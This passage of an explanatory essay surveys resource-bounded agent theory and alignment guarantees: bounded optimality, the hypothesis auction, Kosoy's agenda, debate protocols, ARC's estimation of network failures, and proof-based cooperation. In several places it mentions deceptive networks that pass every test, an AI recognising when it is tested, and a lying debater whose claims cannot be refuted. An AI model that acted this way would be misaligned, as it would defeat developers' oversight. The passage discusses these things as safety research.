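If the designer doesn't know when deadlines tend to come, Russell and Subramanian propose a program that runs the best choice for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the example, it does nothing at first, runs the first method twice, and then runs the third. On the original machine it averages 0.16. On a machine four times faster, it finishes the third method after 2.75 seconds and averages about 0.55.

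A factor of 4 is enough for any pattern of deadlines, provided that the program for each fixed deadline is already the best one. As in Hutter's fastest algorithm, doubling the time limit for each attempt wastes at most this factor. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, this approach doesn't also need a very long search, because the designer already has the three methods and knows how good each one is.

Russell and Subramanian tried their approach on a simulated mail sorter, in which neural networks read the postcodes on letters that arrive at irregular intervals. They had 40 networks to choose from, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, and with no extra computing, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. Running a quick network first provides an answer in case the next letter comes early. The method requires knowing only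 each network's running time and accuracy, not how it reads the postcodes.

The pair also dispute the lesson that Yudkowsky draws from Shannon's chess program. They believe, but say they haven't proved, that simple designs which eventually reach the ideal answer may be a bad starting point for designs that work within limits. They expect the details of the best limited programs to be "rather arcane". If they are right, a developer could have a bounded-optimal program without understanding it, which would disappoint anyone who hoped to make AI safe by understanding how it works.

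### An auction among hypotheses

Bounded optimality leaves it to the designer to find a good program. Oesterheld and colleagues instead describe an agent that learns which programs to follow. It faces an endless series of decisions, and each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

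In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promises and the rewards in those tests grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or bet that a binary digit of pi is 1. The bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise. Each decision concerns a new digit, too far along to calculate. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises 0.6. Its promises always come true, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually estimate its own reward at 0.6 or more. By the first condition, it must then earn 0.6 on average. If no efficient method predicts the digits, betting earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent has to take the sure reward nearly every time. If the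 sure reward were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 would push the agent towards betting.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis recommends a choice and predicts its reward. It bids the predicted reward, or its account balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. That bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much reward runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can bid again later. Finding the highest bid is far easier than finding the prices in a logical inductor.

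The overhead is unusually small. If every hypothesis takes at most about *g*(*t*) steps on decision *t*, the agent takes about *g*(*t*)·*q*(*t*) steps, where *q* can be practically any function that grows without limit, however slowly. For example, *q*(*t*) could be the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of *t*, which is 4 at decision 65,536 and doesn't reach 10 until decision 2<sup>1,024</sup>.

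Under mild conditions, the overhead can't stay constant, for much the same reason that a logical inductor must use more computation than its traders. If it did, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

The auction can have an overhead of 10, far below AIXItl's 2<sup>*l*</sup>, only while it has few bidders. The overhead is roughly the number of hypotheses admitted so far, multiplied by an allowance for the slowest. An agent with an overhead of 10 has therefore considered at most about ten programs. If it admitted every program of up to 30 bits, it would have to run about 2 billion of them for each decision, which brings back the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>. The theorem lets a designer replace a large overhead with a long wait for programs to be admitted, but it doesn't offer a way to avoid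 both.

A hypothesis may also have to wait a long time after joining the auction before it can win. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n*·*i*<sup>2</sup>) in round *n*. If the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and bids that much, the tenth needs more than 10<sup>22</sup> rounds to save enough to outbid it. The proof also works with an allowance of 1/(√*n*·*i*<sup>2</sup>), which shortens the wait to about 800 rounds. But the agent's estimates over the first million rounds could then be too high by about 0.003 on average, compared with about 0.00002 for the smaller allowance. Even with the larger allowance, the billionth hypothesis would wait more than 10<sup>34</sup> rounds.

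Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for an arbitrary problem, so they settle for an agent that learns to do well in the limit. Their agent also considers only the reward from the present decision, not its effect on later ones. The way the agent tests hypotheses is a more serious problem for safety. If a hypothesis recommends something irreversible and promises a high enough reward, the agent may have to try it, and a single disaster makes no difference to an average over infinitely many rounds.

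### Kosoy's programme

Vanessa Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents in order to get the proofs of alignment that she thinks are necessary. Her 2023 account of the programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from AIXI and lists its problems. The first is limited computing, which she says speed priors don't solve because they typically lead to agents that are still intractable.

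She also wants guarantees that hold in each possible environment, whereas AIXI does well only on average over all of them. Learning theorists usually state such guarantees as bounds on regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy would have gotten in the same environment. If a learner's total regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000, its average regret is at most 0.001 per round.

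Some agents become optimal in the long run with only polynomial computing time, mainly in worlds with a small number of possible states. But Kosoy points out that the results showing this assume that every mistake is reversible. Without that assumption, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, including when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses to choose from. This means that no polynomial-time method can do it in general unless many other problems thought to be hard can also be solved in polynomial time. Most of the results are also for agents that give no preference to simpler explanations, and none applies to a world as complicated as ours.

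Even when no mistake is irreversible, an agent may need an impractical amount of experience. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent has to enter a password one digit at a time, and a wrong password only sends it back to the start. A 20-bit password contains little information, but the agent needs about half a million attempts on average to find it. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the agent can only find out whether a password is right by trying it. A theory of competitiveness therefore needs a bound on experience as well as a bound on computing.

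Oesterheld and colleagues think regret is the wrong measure when something in the environment predicts the agent. Suppose option A pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent chooses A, and option B pays what A pays plus a quarter of that probability. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret, but it earns only 0.25, the lowest possible amount.

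### Estimates in polynomial time

Kosoy's most direct result about the cost of computing is older than her agenda. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees the number 7614829 on a car's licence plate and bets that it isn't prime. Few people could settle this in their heads. But they can check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, and a rule for how common primes are at that size then gives a chance of a bit over one in five that it is prime. (It is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

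An estimator is a program that produces probabilities of this kind. A polynomial-time estimator *P* is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator *Q*:

> average of (*P* − truth)<sup>2</sup> ≤ average of (*Q* − truth)<sup>2</sup> + *ε*

The true answer is coded as 1 or 0, and *ε* shrinks towards zero as the problems get larger. This is a competitiveness statement for predictions. It limits computing time only loosely, because both programs run in polynomial time but *P* might need *n*<sup>10</sup> steps where *Q* needs *n*<sup>2</sup>. For *n* = 1,000, *P* would then take 10<sup>24</sup> times as many steps as *Q*.

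Kosoy proves that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if the program receives a short piece of advice for each problem size. The advice is the best short program for that size, which may be impossible to compute. Kosoy suggests thinking of such estimators as fast programs that need slow preparation. Running one takes a modest amount of computing, but training one could take an enormous amount, or no amount might be enough.

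A second theorem removes the need for outside advice when people can efficiently generate random examples together with their answers. For instance, they can multiply two primes to get a large number whose prime factors they already know, even though factoring large numbers is hard. The estimator tries every program up to length *l* on *l*<sup>4</sup> examples and uses the one with the smallest error. With *l* = 20, that means about 2 million programs and 160,000 examples, or some 336 billion test runs. Kosoy lets *l* grow only as fast as a logarithm, so the number of test runs remains polynomial. Developers of neural networks also pick a program by its errors on examples, but they use gradient descent because there are too many programs to try them all.

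### Which costs the theorems limit

Some of these results limit computing, some limit the experience a learner needs, and only a few limit both. For example, a theorem by Russell and Subramanian covers designers who must learn decision methods from examples. If each learned method is within 0.02 of the best and the estimates of the methods' quality are accurate to within 0.01, the finished program is very likely to be within 0.04 of the best one. The number of examples needed is polynomial, but the theorem does not limit the learning time.

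Most of Kosoy's recent line of work concerns regret. It addresses the problem that a limited agent can't hold an accurate model of a world larger than itself. In her approach, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies this to a row of slot machines whose odds are partly unknowable, and gives upper and lower bounds on regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that recommend one action in each situation and set a minimum for the sum of its average reward and the value of what follows. These hypotheses resemble the bidders in the auction, except that they also take account of consequences.

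| Result | Computing | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Subramanian: program for unknown deadlines | A machine 4 times faster | The designer already knows how good each method is |
| Russell and Subramanian: learned decision methods | No limit on learning time | A polynomial number of examples |
| Oesterheld and colleagues: auction | About *g*(*t*)·*q*(*t*) per decision | No limit |
| Kosoy: estimator trained on generated examples | Polynomial | *l*<sup>4</sup> examples |
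| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | A regret bound alone sets no limit | Upper and lower bounds on regret |

In 2026 researchers began to fill the gaps. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computation for slot-machine problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent. In four tests with two slot machines each, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses, as the theory requires when those hypotheses leave nothing unspecified. These tests were meant to validate the code, and their setting is far simpler than a language model's.

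Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic her programme would lead to a solution, but that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. Most of the work was still ahead. The programme was still training people in January 2026, when a post linked from the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* invited applications for her mentorship. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth writes that he believes she, like Demski, really wants to implement an agent based on her theory, which would make the agent's cost important too.

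### Do these theories describe trained networks?

Building in a resource limit answers several of the critics' complaints. Dewey feared that a practical approximation would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive, but no approximation is needed when a theorem is about the limited program itself. Shah asked when MIRI's theory would include computational complexity, and these theories have included it from the start.

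The bounds describe neural networks much less well. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets a demanding standard, under which a working theory of bounded rationality would remove the need to run any machine-learning experiment whose outcome it predicts. It also criticizes logical induction for providing no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The newer theories give estimates, but mostly for the worst case.

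A worst-case bound can be true but of little use. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can take 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> different forms. To guarantee that the error rate measured on examples is within one percentage point of the true rate for all of them, a standard bound requires about 55 trillion examples. Developers often manage with far fewer. The tutorial *Extending Generalization Theory to Address Phenomena in Contemporary Machine Learning* (2023) attributes such discrepancies to the worst-case perspective of classical theory, because real data are rarely as bad as the theory allows, and presents variations of the theory that take the data into account.

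The same caution applies to the theorems about overhead. The auction needs a growing overhead only because one of its hypotheses might calculate the agent's choice and recommend something else. Companies are unlikely to build such a program as a product, so a developer who only has to match what competitors sell might need a much smaller *c*, though none of these theorems gives its value.

A developer could apply the theorems to trained networks without explaining how the networks work. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any set of hypotheses, including the set of all three-layer neural networks, and their proof doesn't depend on how a hypothesis arrives at its recommendations. The developer could hold the auction among five trained networks that cost the same to run, and *c* for running would be about 5. A comment on Wyeth's post makes a similar point about Kosoy's approach, that people could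 prove things about a black box that met certain requirements. Somebody would still have to show that a particular network meets those requirements.

Even a theory with a tight bound would still need a definition of "aligned". Russell and Subramanian's score could in principle measure how well the whole future goes by human standards, in a world that contains unaligned rivals. A program that lost to those rivals by computing too slowly would then get a low score, so the definition would not need a separate requirement that the program be competitive. But the best program on the available machine might still lose to them, and nobody knows how to write that score. Kosoy does have a proposal, which she describes as a hypothesised protocol, called Physicalist Superimitation, for an AI that would learn its user's values and act on them.

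## Alignment guarantees that come with a cost bound

No one has proved the whole competitiveness statement, with a definition of "aligned" and a limit on cost in the same theorem. The closest results come from researchers who don't try to define an ideal agent. They assume developers already have a capable AI system and ask how much extra computing and human effort it takes to check what the system does. Some want people to judge debates between AI systems. Others try to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

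### A debate in front of a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because each system looks for the fact that most damages the other's case.

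The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. She also says how many of them are below half a trillion. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half she got wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

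Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to compete with unsafe ones, so they put no restrictions on how developers build the debaters. Once trained, a system could also answer questions without holding a debate, which would keep its running cost low. But their theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob may have to count the primes himself to know which half contains the false count. The theorem limits the judge's work but not the honest debater's, so it puts no limit on *c*.

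Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge shown six random pixels of each image identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge identified 88.9 per cent. Each player simulated 10,000 continuations before every move and had full access to the judge, so the experiment is better evidence that an honest player can win than that it can do so with little computation.

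### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computation as well as the judge's. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, some of which require human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is clear. Alice does the task and writes down every step. Bob looks for a mistake and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can find a mistake by going through the work himself, but if she is honest, he has none to point to.

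They prove that for a task of *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most about *T* log *T* steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. For a task of a million steps, log *T* is about 20, so the overhead is about 20 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For a billion steps, log *T* is only about 30.

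This is nearly the competitiveness statement. The rival's cost *r* is *T*, its score is whether it gets the right answer, and *c* grows very slowly with the size of the task. "Aligned" means the answer is the one people would reach by checking the whole argument carefully.

People don't always agree, so a second theorem treats each human judgement as partly random. It requires that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* points. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she expects three quarters of people to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

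The honest debater then needs about *K*<sup>2</sup>·*T* log *T* steps. The number of human judgements is proportional to *K*<sup>2</sup> and doesn't depend on *T*, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million human opinions on the disputed step even if *K* is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof, with different constants. Developers could train a model to predict these opinions, as Irving and colleagues suggested for ordinary debates, but would then depend on the model's accuracy.

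The larger concession is that the theorem's comparison covers only work that Alice can write out as an argument people could check in full. She may find a plan however she likes, but *T* is the work of showing that the plan is good, which could be far more than the work of finding it. If a rival network finds a good plan in one second and a checkable argument for it takes a million seconds to produce, the real overhead is at least a factor of a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI might do things for which no argument of manageable length exists.

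They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and they leave open what happens when that judgement is wrong. After training, the two systems would continue to debate without human judges, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected. Each answer would therefore require computing for Bob as well as Alice. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for the same kind of task in which only one system argues, without an opponent.

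### Winning without finding the flaw

Writing out a complete argument is a lot of work. If Alice has made a large change to a computer program, she has to explain why every piece of the change works, even though Bob may doubt only one. Splitting the argument into parts and examining only the disputed part would take less work, as in the prime-counting example. But a liar can exploit this method, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

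Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying, but to say which range contains a factor he would have to find one, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. So with almost no effort, Alice can tell a lie that Bob has no practical way to refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments.

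They solve this by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge directly. Alice gets a reward only if she named the right direction, and its size depends on how far off Bob was.

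If one part in ten is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give every part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, as long as he is as uncertain as the situation warrants.

This makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because a dishonest Bob can cast a little doubt on many parts at once. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most *δ* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρδ* of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 100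 steps, any wrong step invalidates the conclusion, so *ρ* is 100. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical parts separately.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. A liar still can't win on average, so the protocol loses usefulness before it loses safety. Every correct answer the protocol rejects adds to the performance loss *ε*, and the theorem doesn't establish how many questions have stable arguments.

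The new protocol can require far fewer debates than older ways of splitting arguments. If Alice splits each claim into ten parts and does this six times, the full argument has a million basic steps. Developers using an older protocol might need a million debates before they saw one in which Bob caught the flaw, whereas the new protocol with *ρ* equal to 2 needs on the order of 64 before training gets a useful signal.

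The bound on Bob's computing is much less encouraging because it contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. If developers want correct answers 95 per cent of the time in the same example, the bound comes to more than 10<sup>20</sup> calls to Alice's model per debate, even with its unspecified constants set to 1. Writing out and checking all million steps would take far less work. Bob may need much less computing than the bound allows, but the theorem guarantees a reduction in work only for far longer arguments.

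The bound also leaves out the cost of finding Bob's strategy. The proof builds the strategy step by step, but each step requires the true answers, so no one could carry out the procedure in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds one. (These bounds come from a version dated July 2026, which corrects an error in the original theorem.)

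| Protocol | Computing by the honest side | Human judgement | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | No limit | A judge that runs in polynomial time | Both debaters play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judgements | About *T* log *T* | A fixed number of judgements | Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgements | About *K*<sup>2</sup>·*T* log *T* | Proportional to *K*<sup>2</sup> | The same, and the result isn't too sensitive to any judgement |
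| Prover-estimator debate | Bob calls Alice's model a number of times that grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup> | One simple claim at the end of each debate | Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part |

### Estimating how often a network fails

A network that answers well in every debate might still do something catastrophic on an input nobody has tried. The usual way to estimate how often this happens is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. If it fails once in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly find no failures.

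*Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how researchers at the Alignment Research Center, including Christiano, hope to do better than random sampling by analysing the network itself. Suppose they find that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating it directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million.

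Their general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is a method that estimates its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The method receives the network's weights and an explanation of its structure. The explanation may be as long as the list of weights, and no human has to understand it.

The method must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on a network behaving on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. This matters because a deceptive network might behave well in every test. The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

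Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, so under a second version of the conjecture, a program that monitors training can build the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If this takes as long as training, *c* for training is 2, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. That would still fail Christiano's older standard, under which alignment's share of the cost should fall towards zero. Making the estimates and retraining the network to reduce them would add to the cost.

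### What works so far

In May 2026 the centre's researchers published theorems and experiments for a simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, basic neural networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training. The method estimates the network's average output by calculating how the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the signals change from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through the network.

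For a fixed number of layers, they prove that sampling takes longer than the method by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the user wants an accurate enough estimate. In their tests, which used layers 256 units wide and gave both approaches the same amount of computing, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

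The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within about 30 per cent, using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. That many random samples would usually have included no such event. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, but Wu and colleagues say other operations currently take up most of the method's running time.

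None of this yet applies to the networks that developers want to check, because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In 2025 the centre reported substantial progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer, but only when training changes the second set of weights and leaves the first random. It has also started a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

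*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's own account of the gaps in the Alignment Research Center's work, says the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher will regard it as "a huge red flag" if this continues even for simple examples. The centre has also spent very little time on estimating how a network will behave on real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

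Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can extract anything from its code beyond the program's output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient study of the finished network could reveal how it works inside. The centre therefore wants to record each piece of structure as it forms during training.

### Checking a system without a theory of agents

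Debate and matching sampling avoid the largest overheads in ideal-agent theory because, unlike AIXItl, they don't have to find a capable program. A developer who holds a debate already has a trained model and needs to add only the arguments and the judging. This fits the easier reading of "for every" in the competitiveness statement, in which the capable program is already given. As in asymptotic bounded optimality, the overhead is measured relative to another program, but this doesn't require a definition of a good agent.

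The two approaches have something in common with the older theories. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* tentatively suggests describing a network's structure using short programs that could have produced it. Solomonoff induction also relies on short programs, but the centre's version would take their running time into account. For example, a short program containing the rules and the learning method could describe AlphaZero, which learned chess and go by playing against itself. That program would take a long time to run, so the explanation might also include longer programs that run faster.

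An agent foundations researcher could reply that these guarantees assume the ideas that a theory of ideal agents was meant to supply. In debate, an answer is correct if human judgement supports each step of the argument for it. The work on matching sampling starts with a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output as catastrophic or not. Writing that detector is much like Soares's problem of telling a computer what counts as diamond. *Competing with sampling* suggests building one from a group of language models that investigate whether an output is suspicious, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it.

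The centre's researcher partly agrees with this reply, since he calls the question of what to align AI to the most neglected part of the centre's agenda. He says that answering it requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, and that this function could be slow and impractical. Such a function is close to what Yudkowsky calls an unbounded solution. In principle, agent foundations could define what people want from an AI, and the centre's methods could check with little computation whether a network does it.

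However, a slow definition might make the check slow too. A method that only matches sampling may use as much computation as running both the network and the detector on many random inputs. If the detector takes a million times as long as the network, the method would have to beat sampling by a wide margin to be good enough. The centre hopes that it will for trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

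The reply is also weaker because agent foundations has not produced a general definition of honesty. AIXI, logical induction and updateless decision theory all lack one. Debate can do without it as long as people can judge single steps, such as whether a piece of code returns the right number. But if they repeatedly make the same mistake, training will reward the debater who exploits it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that a better protocol would have to solve.

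## Whether results about unlimited agents carry over to limited ones and to trained networks

Agent foundations has no definition of honesty, but it does have theorems and arguments about agents with unlimited computing power, and some of them may also be true of real agents. Yudkowsky relies on this when he argues that if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. His inference is sound only under a condition that is easy to overlook.

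### Who gets the extra computing

Suppose a locksmith is designing a lock to keep out burglars. A better workshop can't make her task harder, because she doesn't have to use the new tools. Her task can become harder if the burglars get a better workshop, and if she and the burglars both get one, it may become easier or harder.

Computing works the same way. Let *v*(*a*, *b*) be the best result that a solver with computing budget *a* can guarantee against rivals with budget *b*. It never falls when *a* increases, and it never rises when *b* increases. Whether a result about unlimited agents also holds for limited ones therefore depends on who was unlimited:

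| Who has unlimited computing | Does a proof that the task is impossible carry over? | Does a guarantee of success carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the solver | Yes | Not always |
| Only the rivals | Not always | Yes |
| Both | Not always | Not always |

Wentworth was right that removing a constraint can't make a problem harder, as long as the constraint applied only to the solver. Soares's diamond example meets this condition because it has no rivals. So does Yudkowsky's description of AIXI, which gives unlimited computing to the agent but not to its environment. Doubly-efficient debate instead gives unlimited computing to the dishonest debater. The honest debater can still win, so the guarantee also covers any dishonest debater that developers could train.

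The condition is easier to break when a problem involves several agents, as in MIRI's own work on logical induction. No program can set prices that withstand every computable trader, because one of those traders could calculate the prices first and bet against them. Someone who gave the market and the traders the same unlimited power would conclude that the task was impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues solved it by limiting the traders to polynomial time and letting the market take longer.

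### A key shorter than the message

Cryptography has a similar case. In 1949, Claude Shannon worked out how to hide a message from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. If the message could be anything, the sender and receiver need a random secret key at least as long as the message, and they can use it only once.

There are 17,576 possible three-letter messages. If the key is a single letter that sets how far the sender shifts every letter of the message along the alphabet, an eavesdropper who intercepts the result can try all 26 shifts and rule out the other 17,550 messages. To leave every message possible, the sender needs at least 17,576 possible keys, so the key needs three letters. If each letter of the message gets its own random shift, every message remains as likely as it was before the interception, and the eavesdropper learns nothing.

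Real systems encrypt a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, with a key of 128 bits. A program stretches the key into 8 billion bits that look random, and the sender uses them as if they were a long key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing could try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, and almost certainly only one of them would produce a readable file. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about 10 trillion years.

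Nobody has proved that there is no quicker attack. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is a famous open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers instead assume that certain problems are hard, and for some ciphers they can prove that breaking them would require solving one of those problems.

Hiding a gigabyte of data with a 128-bit key has no solution if everyone has unlimited computing, but seems to have good solutions if everyone's computing is limited. Two strangers can also agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send each other, but only if the eavesdropper's computing is limited. A theorist who insisted on first solving these problems for unlimited computing would have given up on most of modern cryptography.

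In alignment, the AI can be in the eavesdropper's position, as when a developer wants to test it without its recognising the test. An unlimited AI could detect any difference between the test and ordinary use that its inputs reveal, whereas a limited one would miss differences that take too long to find. Limits can also work against the developer. In the debate about the 600-digit number, the lie isn't exposed because the honest debater can't find the factors. An impossibility proof that assumes both the overseer and the AI are unlimited leaves open whether the result holds when both are limited.

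### Programs that cooperate by proof

Other results also hold for limited agents. The clearest example comes from a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code before choosing to cooperate or defect (betray the other).

A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Andrew Critch, then working for MIRI, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them at first gave a correct answer for a valid reason.

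*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Yudkowsky, Christiano and four others, studied programs of this kind with no limit on the length of their proofs. Two such FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out how the theorem applies. FairBot's code guarantees that FairBot cooperates with FairBot if there is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

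No computer can run this version of FairBot, because it would have to search infinitely many proofs before it defected. A real program has to stop after proofs of some length *k*, and the two programs might just keep waiting for each other until they reach that limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that they don't if *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. His version of Löb's theorem is:

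> Suppose the system can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then it can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The theorem requires *f*(*k*) to grow fast enough to leave room for writing the number *k*, which takes about log *k* characters, and for proving that a proof of a given length exists. Critch expects that, in a well-designed system, this proof is longer than the one it describes by only a constant factor. In that case, *f*(*k*) only has to outgrow every multiple of log *k*.

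The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, "if this sentence has a short proof, then *p*(*k*)". Suppose the sentence does have a short proof. The system can verify that proof and combine the two facts into a somewhat longer proof of *p*(*k*). If this still fits within *f*(*k*) characters, *p*(*k*) is true by assumption. This shows that if the sentence has a short proof, then *p*(*k*), which is what the sentence says, so we have proved the sentence. Our proof is also short when *k* is large, because the number *k* is the only part that gets longer, and even 10<sup>100</sup> takes only 333 binary digits to write. So the sentence has a short proof, and *p*(*k*) is true.

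For two FairBots, *p*(*k*) is the statement that they cooperate when their limit is *k*, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The length of the proof of cooperation grows only with log *k*, so once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it.

Critch extends this to programs that differ from each other. An earlier program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, so it defected if the opponent's code contained even an extra comment. Critch requires only that each program cooperate whenever there is a proof of at most *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) characters that its opponent will cooperate, where *ℓ* is the length of the opponent's code and *G* is an increasing function with *G*(*ℓ*) greater than 6·*f*(2<sup>*ℓ*</sup>). As before, *f* must grow faster than the lengths needed for self-reference but more slowly than *k*. Two programs that meet these conditions cooperate whenever both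 of their limits are above some threshold. For example, if *f*(*k*) is (log *k*)<sup>2</sup>, then *G*(*ℓ*) must be more than 6*ℓ*<sup>2</sup>, which allows more than 6 million extra characters of proof against an opponent 1,000 characters long.

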